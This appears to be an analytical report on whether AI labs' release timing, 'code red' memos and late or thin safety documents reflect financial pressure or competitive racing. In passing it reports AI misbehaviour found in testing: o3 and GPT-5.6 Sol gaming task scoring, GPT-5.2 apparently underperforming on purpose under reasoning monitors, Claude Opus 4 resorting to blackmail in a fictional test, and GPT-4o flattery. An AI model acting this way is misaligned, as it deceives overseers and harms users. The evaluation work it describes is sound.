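A rough test counts each round or share sale once, on its first date in the table, and each listing twice, when the company submits its draft S-1 and when it starts its investor tour. It excludes events without an exact day. Of the ten remaining events, seven fall within 14 days of one of the company's own releases (five of six at Anthropic and two of four at OpenAI). Between 1 January 2025 and 19 November 2026, 40% of days were that close to an Anthropic release in the table, and 44% to an OpenAI one. Ten random dates would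 therefore produce about four matches on average, and seven or more about 7% of the time. Adding the missing Opus models would make chance matches more common.

There is a hint of a pattern, mostly at Anthropic, but it depends heavily on how one funding round is dated. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) lists OpenAI's $110 billion in February and its $122 billion in March separately. They look like one round, because the $730 billion valuation before the investment plus $122 billion equals the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI announced on 31 March. If the round is dated 31 March instead of 27 February, GPT-5.4 no longer matches it and the total falls to six. Chance alone would produce six or more matches about 20% of the time.

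Treating Anthropic's public S-1, share pricing and first trade as three more matches would also inflate the count, because those dates all followed from one decision to list in November. The investor tour, for example, began 15 days after the public S-1, the shortest gap that US rules allow.

The same calendar can be used to test whether Anthropic and OpenAI race each other to release. Six of Anthropic's ten releases fell within the original 14-day window of an OpenAI release, and at least that many would do so by chance a quarter of the time. Three came within two days, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, and three or more would occur only about 4% of the time. But the two-day window was chosen after those pairs were noticed, so the 4% figure overstates the evidence for racing.

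### Launches on the same day or in the same week

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. The change is good evidence that Anthropic wanted to be first, but 15 minutes is too short to have cut much safety testing. To show that racing affected a safety decision, an observer would need to know when the company first chose the date and how much testing it had planned before then.

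Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round a week later, so financial pressure could also explain the launch date. However, investors negotiate a round that large over weeks or months and would hardly care whether the model came out on the same morning as OpenAI's. Customers and journalists might care, because they can compare the two products immediately. If a rival launches every eight weeks, a company that ignored it and chose a date for financial reasons alone would launch within two days of it about 9% of the time (5 days in 56). A company racing its rival should do so more often. A close match in dates is therefore stronger evidence of racing than of financial pressure, unless the company wants to beat its rival to impress investors.

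The two companies may also have been following the same calendar. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places both February models in a burst of releases around the Lunar New Year. If companies avoid the same holidays and aim for the same busy weeks, their launches will bunch together even when they aren't responding to each other.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra; Claims Lead Over Claude Fable 5.1* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed Astra beat Fable 5.1 on several benchmarks. The comparison shows that OpenAI was watching its rival, but it is weak evidence that the rival's release affected the launch date, because a company can add a rival's scores to an announcement the day before launch.

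A company can respond to a rival's launch within days only if it has something nearly ready. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a Google model reached the top of a public ranking on 14 November 2024 and that an OpenAI model replaced it by 20 November. The study also found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants in the month before it released Llama 4. But testing several variants of a model is different from holding back a finished flagship. Taboga describes quick releases by US companies after the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, but found no public evidence that they keep models in reserve to respond to rivals.

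### Launches before a share sale

*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that within two weeks both companies had warned about the pace of AI, released new flagship models and confidentially filed to go public. Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 on 1 June and released Fable 5 eight days later.

June was an odd time to launch Fable 5 if Anthropic wanted to impress the buyers of its shares. The public couldn't read the draft filing for the offering, the shares didn't trade until 171 days after Anthropic submitted it, and by then Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 twice. A better financial explanation is that a June launch gave Anthropic a full quarter of Fable sales to report before the offering. But those sales seem to have been modest. Fable made up 11% of spending on Anthropic's models in data that the payments company Ramp released in August, according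 to Hindustan Times.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how a third party can set a release date. *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (Deutscher, 2026) presented the 26 June launch as a response to Anthropic. TMTPost's *GPT-5.6来了，Fable 5慌了？* reports that OpenAI first gave the model to only about 20 organisations because the US government wanted a staged release, and opened it to everyone on 9 July.

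The Korea Times described Opus 5.5 as a response to OpenAI ahead of Anthropic's IPO, but the mechanical test, which uses a 14-day window, detects neither motive. The model came out 19 days after Astra, 34 days before the public S-1 and 58 days before the first trade. The description could still be right. Nineteen days may be a reasonable time to prepare a response. Anthropic's managers may also have expected in September to list sooner than they did, since *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had been ready to file publicly after the summer before it pushed its plans back. A better test would use the listing date managers expected at the time, but outsiders seldom know it.

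Fable 5.2 launched one day before the investor tour, the closest match in the table. Anthropic controlled both dates, so it could have hurried the model to meet the tour or scheduled the tour to follow the model. But it had little room to move the tour, because share sales usually stop around Thanksgiving, which fell on 26 November. Anthropic also had a product reason for the launch, since customers found Fable expensive and the new version cost 20% less. The extra testing Anthropic reported is some evidence against a rush, but it could have tested for longer than last time and still stopped sooner than it would have without the tour.

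GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, while OpenAI was raising up to $20 billion. OpenAI had already received or agreed $15 billion by 12 November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, so at most a quarter of the round was still open at launch. This weakens the idea that OpenAI launched Astra to win over investors, unless they had seen the model privately or OpenAI had promised them a launch date. It doesn't rule out financial pressure in general. Interfax-Ukraine also reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than OpenAI's revenue of about $10 billion.

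### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Google had announced the date well in advance, so OpenAI could plan around it.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush through new tests for catastrophic risks so that the company could keep its May launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. An employee on the testing team told the paper that the tests were completed in a single week and were sufficient, but that the company was rethinking how it worked. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

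People with direct knowledge described what happened to the tests, which is much better evidence than a pair of dates. Both sides agree that the staff were under strain but disagree about whether the tests suffered. The lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents goes further, alleging that OpenAI had planned months of testing.

Racing Google is the most likely explanation for the date, because Google's conference explains why the launch had to come before 14 May and a financial motive doesn't. OpenAI's next big funding round closed on 2 October 2024, 142 days after the launch, so investors would have had plenty of time to judge a model released in June. OpenAI also gave free users access to GPT-4o, which costs money at first. A financial motive is still possible, because free users can make a company more valuable and OpenAI may already have been thinking about its next round.

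### Planned schedules

A company that planned its launch months ahead can appear to be reacting to a rival or an investor. Suppose Larkspur decides in January to release a model every spring and autumn. It raises money in the spring because its annual accounts are ready then, and its rival Tansy launches in the spring in time for an industry conference. Larkspur's spring releases will coincide with its funding rounds and Tansy's launches every year, though neither affects its schedule.

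Launches can also come in planned sequences. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with two cheaper models in the same month, and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained them with similar methods. If an observer counts all three as separate releases, they get three chances to find a match from a single plan.

The best evidence of a planned schedule is a date that the company fixed before it knew about the rival's launch or the funding round. If Larkspur's internal calendar from January gives 12 May as the launch date and Tansy first announces a launch in April, the announcement can't have influenced Larkspur's original choice of date. It could still have led Larkspur to keep that date when the tests ran late, and what happened to the tests matters more for a safety decision than how the date was chosen.

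### What would point to money

A launch date promised to investors, or a payment that depended on the launch, would be much stronger evidence of financial pressure than a funding round around the same time. If Larkspur told investors in March that it would launch by June, then cut its safety tests in May while its rival Tansy wasn't launching anything, financial pressure would be the obvious explanation.

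Investors can make large sums depend on what a developer does by a deadline. SoftBank's 2025 agreement with OpenAI allowed SoftBank to cut its investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year. In February 2026, Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at first and the rest once certain conditions were met. The SoftBank condition concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, and no public evidence ties either investment to a model's release date.

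Comparing major releases with minor updates could help show whether launch timing reflects financial pressure or just a shared calendar. *Real Option AI* (2025), a theoretical paper, predicts that a company's debts will affect the timing of major releases that are hard to undo, but not of small updates it can easily reverse. If major releases clustered around financial deadlines and small updates didn't, that would favour a financial explanation. If both clustered, holidays or the end of the quarter would be a likelier cause.

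Anthropic's IPO lets observers set up a test in advance of whether a need for money was driving its release dates. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to "business or political pressure", and said the company was now in a stronger financial position, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that. If Anthropic was releasing models quickly because it needed the IPO money, the next gap should be longer. A new Fable before 17 January 2027 would make the gap the shortest yet, which would be evidence against that explanation, though not against pressure from shareholders for growth.

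## "Code red" memos

An urgent internal memo sometimes names the threat that prompted it, which a release date can't do.

In a "code red", a company moves staff and computing power to one goal, pauses other projects and usually sets a deadline. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Fidji Simo calling it a signal that the company wants to "marshal resources in one particular area". Her colleague Brad Lightcap said many businesses do the same. In *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025), he calls it "quite refreshing" for a company "doing a bazillion things".

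Google set the precedent for code reds in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. According to Fortune, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten Google's search engine. Google later merged its two AI divisions, and by December 2023 its Gemini model matched ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Google had plenty of cash throughout, so a code red doesn't imply that a company is short of money. But Google was also protecting its search revenue, so the case doesn't separate competitive racing from financial motives.

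### Altman's memo

Google released Gemini 3 to good reviews in November 2025. The Gemini app had already grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website fell in November. OpenAI was already worried before the release. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October, under a milder "code orange", that OpenAI aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

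Bloomberg Law reported that on 1 December Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. He delayed advertising, AI agents, shopping features and a daily news digest called Pulse. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he also told staff to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks. He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personal, and to answer a wider range of questions. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* (Tangermann) adds that he wanted OpenAI "at the top of things like LM arena", a public ranking in which users pick the better of two answers.

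OpenAI had declared code reds before, over the Chinese developer DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude. The company said this one would last longer because of the holidays, and planned to end it in late January with a second big product update.

### Whether the memo brought GPT-5.2 forward

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| November | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| 25 November | An outside tester, Matt Shumer, gets access to GPT-5.2 |
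| 1 December | Altman sends the memo |
| 5 December | The Verge reports that OpenAI has moved GPT-5.2 from later in December to 9 December |
| 11 December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

The Verge's report relied on unnamed sources. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*, which relays it, presents the new release date as a response to the memo. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees wanted more time to improve the model and that executives overruled them. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review of the model, notes that this could mean a reckless push or just that three employees out of 25 wanted longer. Wanting time to improve the model is also different from asking for more safety tests.

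OpenAI disputed this account. Simo denied that the release was rushed, and executives said it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Kahn reported that they also said business customers, including Notion and Shopify, had tested the model for "several weeks". Shumer had access six days before the memo, which supports their claim. But these customers were testing the model's performance, and the version they used may not have been the one OpenAI released.

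Both accounts could be mostly true if OpenAI changed the date before Altman sent the memo. Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality* reports that the memo promised a new reasoning model for the following week. If so, OpenAI had picked the launch week by 1 December, when Gemini 3 was already out. The Verge's sources would be right that OpenAI moved the date, and Simo that the code red didn't set it. The executives' statement about Gemini 3 would then be true of the model, which took months to build, but not of its release date.

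The product also supports Simo's account. In his memo, Altman asked for a faster and more personal chatbot, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presented the model as a tool for professional work. OpenAI reportedly planned another release in January to improve speed and personality, which sounds much closer to what Altman had asked for.

If The Verge's sources were right, OpenAI gained at most 20 days, the difference between 11 and 31 December. No public evidence shows whether it would have spent any of those days on safety tests.

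### Testing the motives

The table compares four of the memo's instructions with possible motives, treating a shortage of cash and a need for growth separately.

| Instruction | Shortage of cash | Need for growth | Competitive racing | Product reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay advertising and shopping | Poor fit | Fits if the delay is short | Good fit | Fits if they distract from the main product |
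| Pause Sora | Good fit if it costs more than it earns | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Reach the top of LM Arena | Little bearing | Fits, since rankings attract customers | Good fit | Weak fit |
| Make ChatGPT faster and more reliable | Little bearing | Good fit | Fits | Good fit |

The advertising delay is weak evidence that OpenAI was not short of cash. Kahn and colleagues describe advertising and shopping as major sources of revenue that OpenAI was counting on to break even by 2030. But advertising had not started, so OpenAI gave up future sales rather than existing revenue. On 16 January 2026, before the eight weeks were over, it announced that it would begin testing ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI also relied on investors for much of its cash, and they might have worried more about ChatGPT losing users than about advertising starting a few weeks late.

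A need for growth explains the memo better. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, summarises the Journal's reporting of a fear that OpenAI might not be able to pay for $1.4 trillion of deals if ChatGPT fell out of favour. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI would lose the businesses that pay to build on its models if Google overtook it on performance, and could lose subscribers too if Google gave Gemini away. Both worries are plausible, but they come from a reporter's summary and a former employee rather than from the memo's quoted text.

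OpenAI's earlier code reds suggest that it would have reacted to Gemini 3 even without its $1.4 trillion of commitments. It signed most of those deals later in 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January. The DeepSeek code red probably came soon after R1, and if so, a rival's success was enough to trigger one before OpenAI had signed most of the deals. The commitments may still have made the December code red longer or stricter.

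Schechner and colleagues say in the Journal that Altman was favouring ChatGPT's popularity over the company's quest for artificial general intelligence (AI that can outthink people at almost any task). This detail fits racing less well than the rest of their account does, because a company that cared only about technical leadership would protect that research. But the suggestion that OpenAI might have to pause the quest seems to be the reporters' interpretation, and improving ChatGPT also requires better models.

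Racing and the need for growth probably both contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more. It gives the least support to a shortage of cash. Product reasons alone may have justified some of the changes, since one employee told Kahn and colleagues that other projects had been distracting staff.

### What the memo shows about safety

In the reported passages, Altman does not tell staff to shorten safety tests. Journalists who had read such an order would almost certainly have quoted it, so the memo probably didn't contain one. Managers could still have cut tests to meet the new priorities without written instructions from him.

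The memo's clearest link to safety is its call for "better use of user signals". These include one-click ratings, which OpenAI can use to train a model in place of professional evaluations. Schechner and colleagues report that relying on such ratings had greatly increased ChatGPT use, but had also helped make GPT-4o so flattering that critics said it worsened some users' severe mental-health problems. Altman reportedly thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from using these signals.

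OpenAI already knew that protecting users could reduce use of the product. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman* reports that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors that engagement had cooled and linked this to changes that reduced harmful outputs. Platformer, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, reports that OpenAI then spent much of late 2025 trying to raise engagement without bringing the harm back. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to reconsider a safety measure, which is much more specific than a general conflict between safety and money. This doesn't show that OpenAI weakened the measure, and a company competing with Google for users would have had the same reason.

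OpenAI published GPT-5.2's system card on launch day, and it contains both good and bad results. The model has two main versions: Instant, which answers quickly, and Thinking, which reasons first. The table gives some of the scores from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Most of the prompts were deliberately difficult, so the scores don't describe ordinary use unless the table says so.

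| Result | Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers about mental health | Thinking | 68.4% | 91.5% |
| Safe answers to users at risk of emotional reliance | Thinking | 78.5% | 95.5% |
| Safe answers on hateful content | Instant | 89.7% | 80.2% |
| Safe answers despite jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safeguards) | Instant | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Deceptive answers in ordinary use | Thinking | 7.7% | 1.6% |
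| Invented answers about missing images, under strict formatting rules | Thinking | 34.3% | 88.8% |

OpenAI attributed some of the jailbreak failures to faulty grading and said the rest appeared to be a real decline, which it would investigate for future updates. The weaknesses in GPT-5.2 are little evidence that the code red memo lowered OpenAI's standards, though a company in less of a hurry might have fixed the decline before release. OpenAI was already releasing models with known weaknesses before the memo, including GPT-5.1, which scored poorly on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

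The card also reports that the security company Irregular tested the model's hacking skills and that Apollo Research tested it for deception and sabotage. OpenAI evidently didn't drop external testing to meet the date, but the card doesn't state how long the tests took or whether OpenAI had planned to run them for longer. It also has no separate score for flattery, the fault most closely connected with user ratings. Even a good score would reveal little about the memo's effect, because ten days left almost no time to retrain GPT-5.2 on those ratings. Models released in 2026 would provide better evidence.

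On 24 April 2026 OpenAI added a section to the card about whether a monitor can detect bad behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking did somewhat worse than GPT-5 Thinking overall. In some tests it seemed to underperform deliberately, even though its reasoning said it should not use the hint that encouraged this. One of the section's two sets of tests comes from a 2026 paper, so at least part of the four-month gap after launch is not evidence that OpenAI launched before finishing its tests.

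OpenAI also delayed a feature that might have increased engagement, moving the "adult mode" it had promised for December to early 2026. Simo said the company was still working on identifying teenagers without mistaking adults for them. The code red may also have taken staff away from the project, but if growth had overridden every other concern, OpenAI would have had a reason to launch the feature on time.

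*GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* found no sign of recklessness in this release but raised concerns about the pace. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 only a month earlier, and it published another safety card on 18 December for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version built for programming. If OpenAI launches a model every month, each may get less attention even if no single launch looks rushed.

### OpenAI's refocusing in 2026

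OpenAI's problems continued after the eight weeks ended. The Decoder (2026) reports that OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and then an internal revenue target for the first quarter of 2026. The Decoder also puts OpenAI's data-centre commitments at about $600 billion, far below the $1.4 trillion in earlier reports but still large enough that OpenAI badly needs to grow. The missed targets make the fear that Keegan described look realistic, although Altman couldn't have known about them when he wrote the memo.

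By August OpenAI was winding down Sora and a partnership with Disney, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Closing Sora fits cost-cutting better than an eight-week pause, because a company doesn't have to give up a product for good to deal with a temporary emergency. But eWeek presents the closures as a response to Anthropic's success, and says OpenAI was promising a "safety-first approach" at the same time. Altman told TIME that OpenAI had made mistakes in its products and had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Those reasons aren't financial, but the missed revenue target also gave him a financial reason to make the same changes.

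## Late, thin or missing safety documents

OpenAI published GPT-5.2's system card on the day it launched the model, despite the code red. Earlier in 2025, however, several major models had late or very short system cards, or none.

### What an observer can measure

The simplest measure is the number of days between the public's first access to a model and the publication of its system card. Both dates need checking. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone on 25 March 2025 but labelled it experimental, so a count from the finished version's release would start too late. The date printed on a card can also be wrong. The web copy of OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini is dated 1 March 2024, 411 days before OpenAI released the models.

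A model card's length is a poor guide to the strength of the lab's safety case. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents and notes that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro is short, but most of the argument is in a separate safety report. Samadi suggests checking instead whether a reader can follow the reasoning from a test result to a risk threshold, and then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Readers can do this for chemistry and biology in Meta's report on Muse Spark, its 2026 flagship model. Meta found that the model probably reached the company's high-risk category without safeguards, and judged the remaining risk acceptable with them.

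A card can also mention a subject without disclosing much about it. The o3 card has a paragraph on how OpenAI acquires training data, but Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero on the item for explaining this.

Developers often keep adjusting a model while people test it, so the tested version may differ from the released one. OpenAI warned of this in its o1 system card, according to Samadi. The length of outside testing also matters, because some abilities take time to find.

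The last check is whether the company kept its own promises. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google and other developers promised the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. In Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to be open about its risk assessments and about how outsiders took part in them. As Nolan and Kahn describe the pledges, none has a deadline, so a company can be late without clearly breaking one.

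### The cases of 2025

| Model | First public access | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February | Card on 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Six-page card in mid-April, longer report in late June | About 3 weeks for the card |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Early April | Short card by 9 April | A few days at most |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | |
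| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Card dated 20 August | 1 to 6 weeks |

Deep Research is a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI launched it on 2 February, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI's second AI agent has been officially released*, and offered it first to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. OpenAI published the tool's system card on the day it opened the tool to $20-a-month subscribers, as Willison (2025) noted in *25th February 2025*. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that the company carried out safety tests before the first launch. If so, the company delayed only the disclosure of those tests.

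Google gave several explanations for the missing model card when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 2 April it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day its head of product for Gemini said there was no card because the release was experimental, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. When the card appeared, Google said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the card "meager" and thought Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had a new policy of holding back results until the full release.

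In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the first would not learn that the institute's checks played no part in the decision to release the model.

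OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was "not a frontier model", and pointed out that o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. This argument has some force, because the White House pledge covered only models that advanced the state of the art. But OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which did have a system card. Willison (2025) notes in *GPT-4.1* that the model also beat GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks.

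Meta published its Llama 4 card promptly, but Kahn and Nolan found it about as short and vague as Google's. xAI launched Grok 4 a day after an earlier version had produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler", which the presenters didn't mention, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). xAI still hadn't published a card on 17 July, when Nolan criticised its absence in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "last updated" in August, so the company may have published an earlier version.

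### How long the testers had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* adds that testers had up to six months for GPT-4 and that some of the model's dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. Testers working at the same pace for only a week would have missed them.

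One person familiar with the testing of o3 said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Demand is a commercial motive, but a company with plenty of money would also want to meet it. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) presented the same report as a story about racing. Neither account quotes anyone who blamed a shortage of money.

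OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. Automation is a reasonable explanation for spending less time on existing tests, but a less convincing one for spending less time looking for unexpected abilities, where GPT-4's long testing period seems to have helped.

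The best public figures on testing time are for METR, a non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. According to OpenAI's o3 system card, METR worked with earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini for 15 days. That is longer than the "days" in the newspaper report but far shorter than six months. The newspaper and OpenAI could both be right, since different testers may have had different amounts of time.

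Fifteen days was enough for METR to detect o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. But according to OpenAI's summary, METR also thought that testing a model after training gives only limited assurance. More time would therefore have helped only up to a point.

### Flagship releases of 2026

The table covers five of the year's important models. A blank cell means that the detail is unconfirmed.

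| Developer and model | Release | Safety document | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners only | 244-page card, 7 April | |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April | Long report, published by 3 June | The report includes outside evaluations |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 23 April | Card, 23 April | |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Preview 26 June, everyone 9 July | | METR tested the final version and reported on 26 June |
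| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Grok 4.5 | 9 July | Card, first publication date unclear | |

The date for GPT-5.5's card comes from NeuronFeed, a secondary source that also says OpenAI updated the card the next day. For Muse Spark, 3 June is only the date of Samadi's article about the report, so Meta may well have published the report on launch day.

The Mythos Preview card is about twice as long as the 120-page card Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic took on very large compute commitments and prepared for an IPO around this time, so if financial pressure made safety documents thinner, the newer card should have been shorter. The comparison is rough, though, because a model with unusually dangerous hacking skills needs more explanation.

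Outside testing of GPT-5.6 Sol was better than that of o3 in one respect, since METR (2026) had the final version, but the results were still unclear. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that this estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

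OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says the staff didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information. If a model has no published outside evaluation, nobody outside the developer may have tested it, or the developer may not have let the testers publish.

xAI's record is the hardest to assess. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use, loss of control and several dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons. Three months later Grok 4.5 launched without any card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* now exists in at least two versions, so the company either published it late or Park overlooked it. One trade-press report isn't enough to settle this, but a dated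 copy in a web archive might be. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had completed its IPO in June, so the group had just raised money when Grok 4.5 came out.

### Does lateness point to a need for money?

Google and Meta both had ample cash when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and Meta published a thin one. If rich developers are about as likely as poor ones to have late, thin or missing safety documents, these lapses are little evidence of a shortage of money, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Five cases can't establish those rates, especially since the cases are well known only because critics complained about them.

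Companies are also unlikely to skimp on a card to save money, because the staff time it takes costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Financial pressure is more likely to bring the launch forward, so that the model comes out before the card is ready. A late card is therefore weak evidence about motive unless the observer already has some reason to think money set the launch date.

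Two of OpenAI's own releases make a better comparison. It released GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April 2025, and o3 with one two days later. Its finances and rivals were the same both times, so neither can explain the difference by itself. OpenAI said it left out the card because GPT-4.1 was the less advanced model, which would account for the difference. Financial pressure could still have made the company more eager to find an exemption.

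OpenAI also published its system cards more promptly as its financial pressure grew. Deep Research's card was 23 days late in early 2025, before OpenAI signed most of its large compute deals. GPT-5.5's card came out on launch day, after OpenAI had missed an internal revenue target. This is some evidence against a simple link between financial pressure and late cards, but public criticism and new laws may have masked a real link.

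Several other explanations fit particular cases:

- **An experimental release.** Google and OpenAI both published more as they moved towards a full release, which supports this explanation for the timing. It doesn't make the delay harmless, because anyone could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free. The British lawmakers asked Google to treat the first day of public access as deployment.
- **A small team.** This could apply to a young company like xAI, but hardly to Google. A team may also be small because the company wanted to save money, so an observer would need to know when and why it got that way.
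- **Legal review.** Lawyers can delay a document or remove details from it. But METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol went through OpenAI's review and still appeared on the first day of the preview, so review needn't cause a delay if the company plans for it.
- **Secrecy.** A detailed card can help rivals or embarrass the developer. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test, and some people said this made them distrust the company. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, thought the backlash could make other developers less open. Fear of losing customers is a commercial motive, but rich companies have it too.

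Politics may have affected every developer. Nolan and Kahn point out that the Trump administration had signalled lighter regulation by early 2025, which made it less risky to neglect promises to the previous government. This would help explain why companies with very different finances fell short on safety documents within a few months of each other. Bankston and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute both blamed competition instead, which is also plausible, but they were judging from outside the companies.

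### Scored comparisons of safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

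Microsoft was also among the twelve and had far more money than Anthropic, so wealth alone doesn't explain these scores. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

The study is more useful for showing how much room the frameworks leave for financial pressure. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues note that in other industries, such checks help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. A developer that lacks them could cut its tests under financial pressure and still follow its own rules.

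They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

### What a missing document means since 2026

Until 2026, a US developer that didn't publish a card usually broke a voluntary promise at most. Under California's SB 53, a missing card now means either that the law doesn't cover the model or that the developer may have broken the law. The law defines "frontier" by the computing power used in training, so the company's own view of the term matters less. In its updated framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) says it complies with the law. If Grok 4.5 did launch without any report, that would be harder to excuse than Grok 4's late card.

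The law also makes a card's on-time publication less informative, because a developer that publishes on launch day may be careful and well funded or may just be obeying the law. Observers can learn more from which tests the card reports, which version of the model the testers had and how long they had it.

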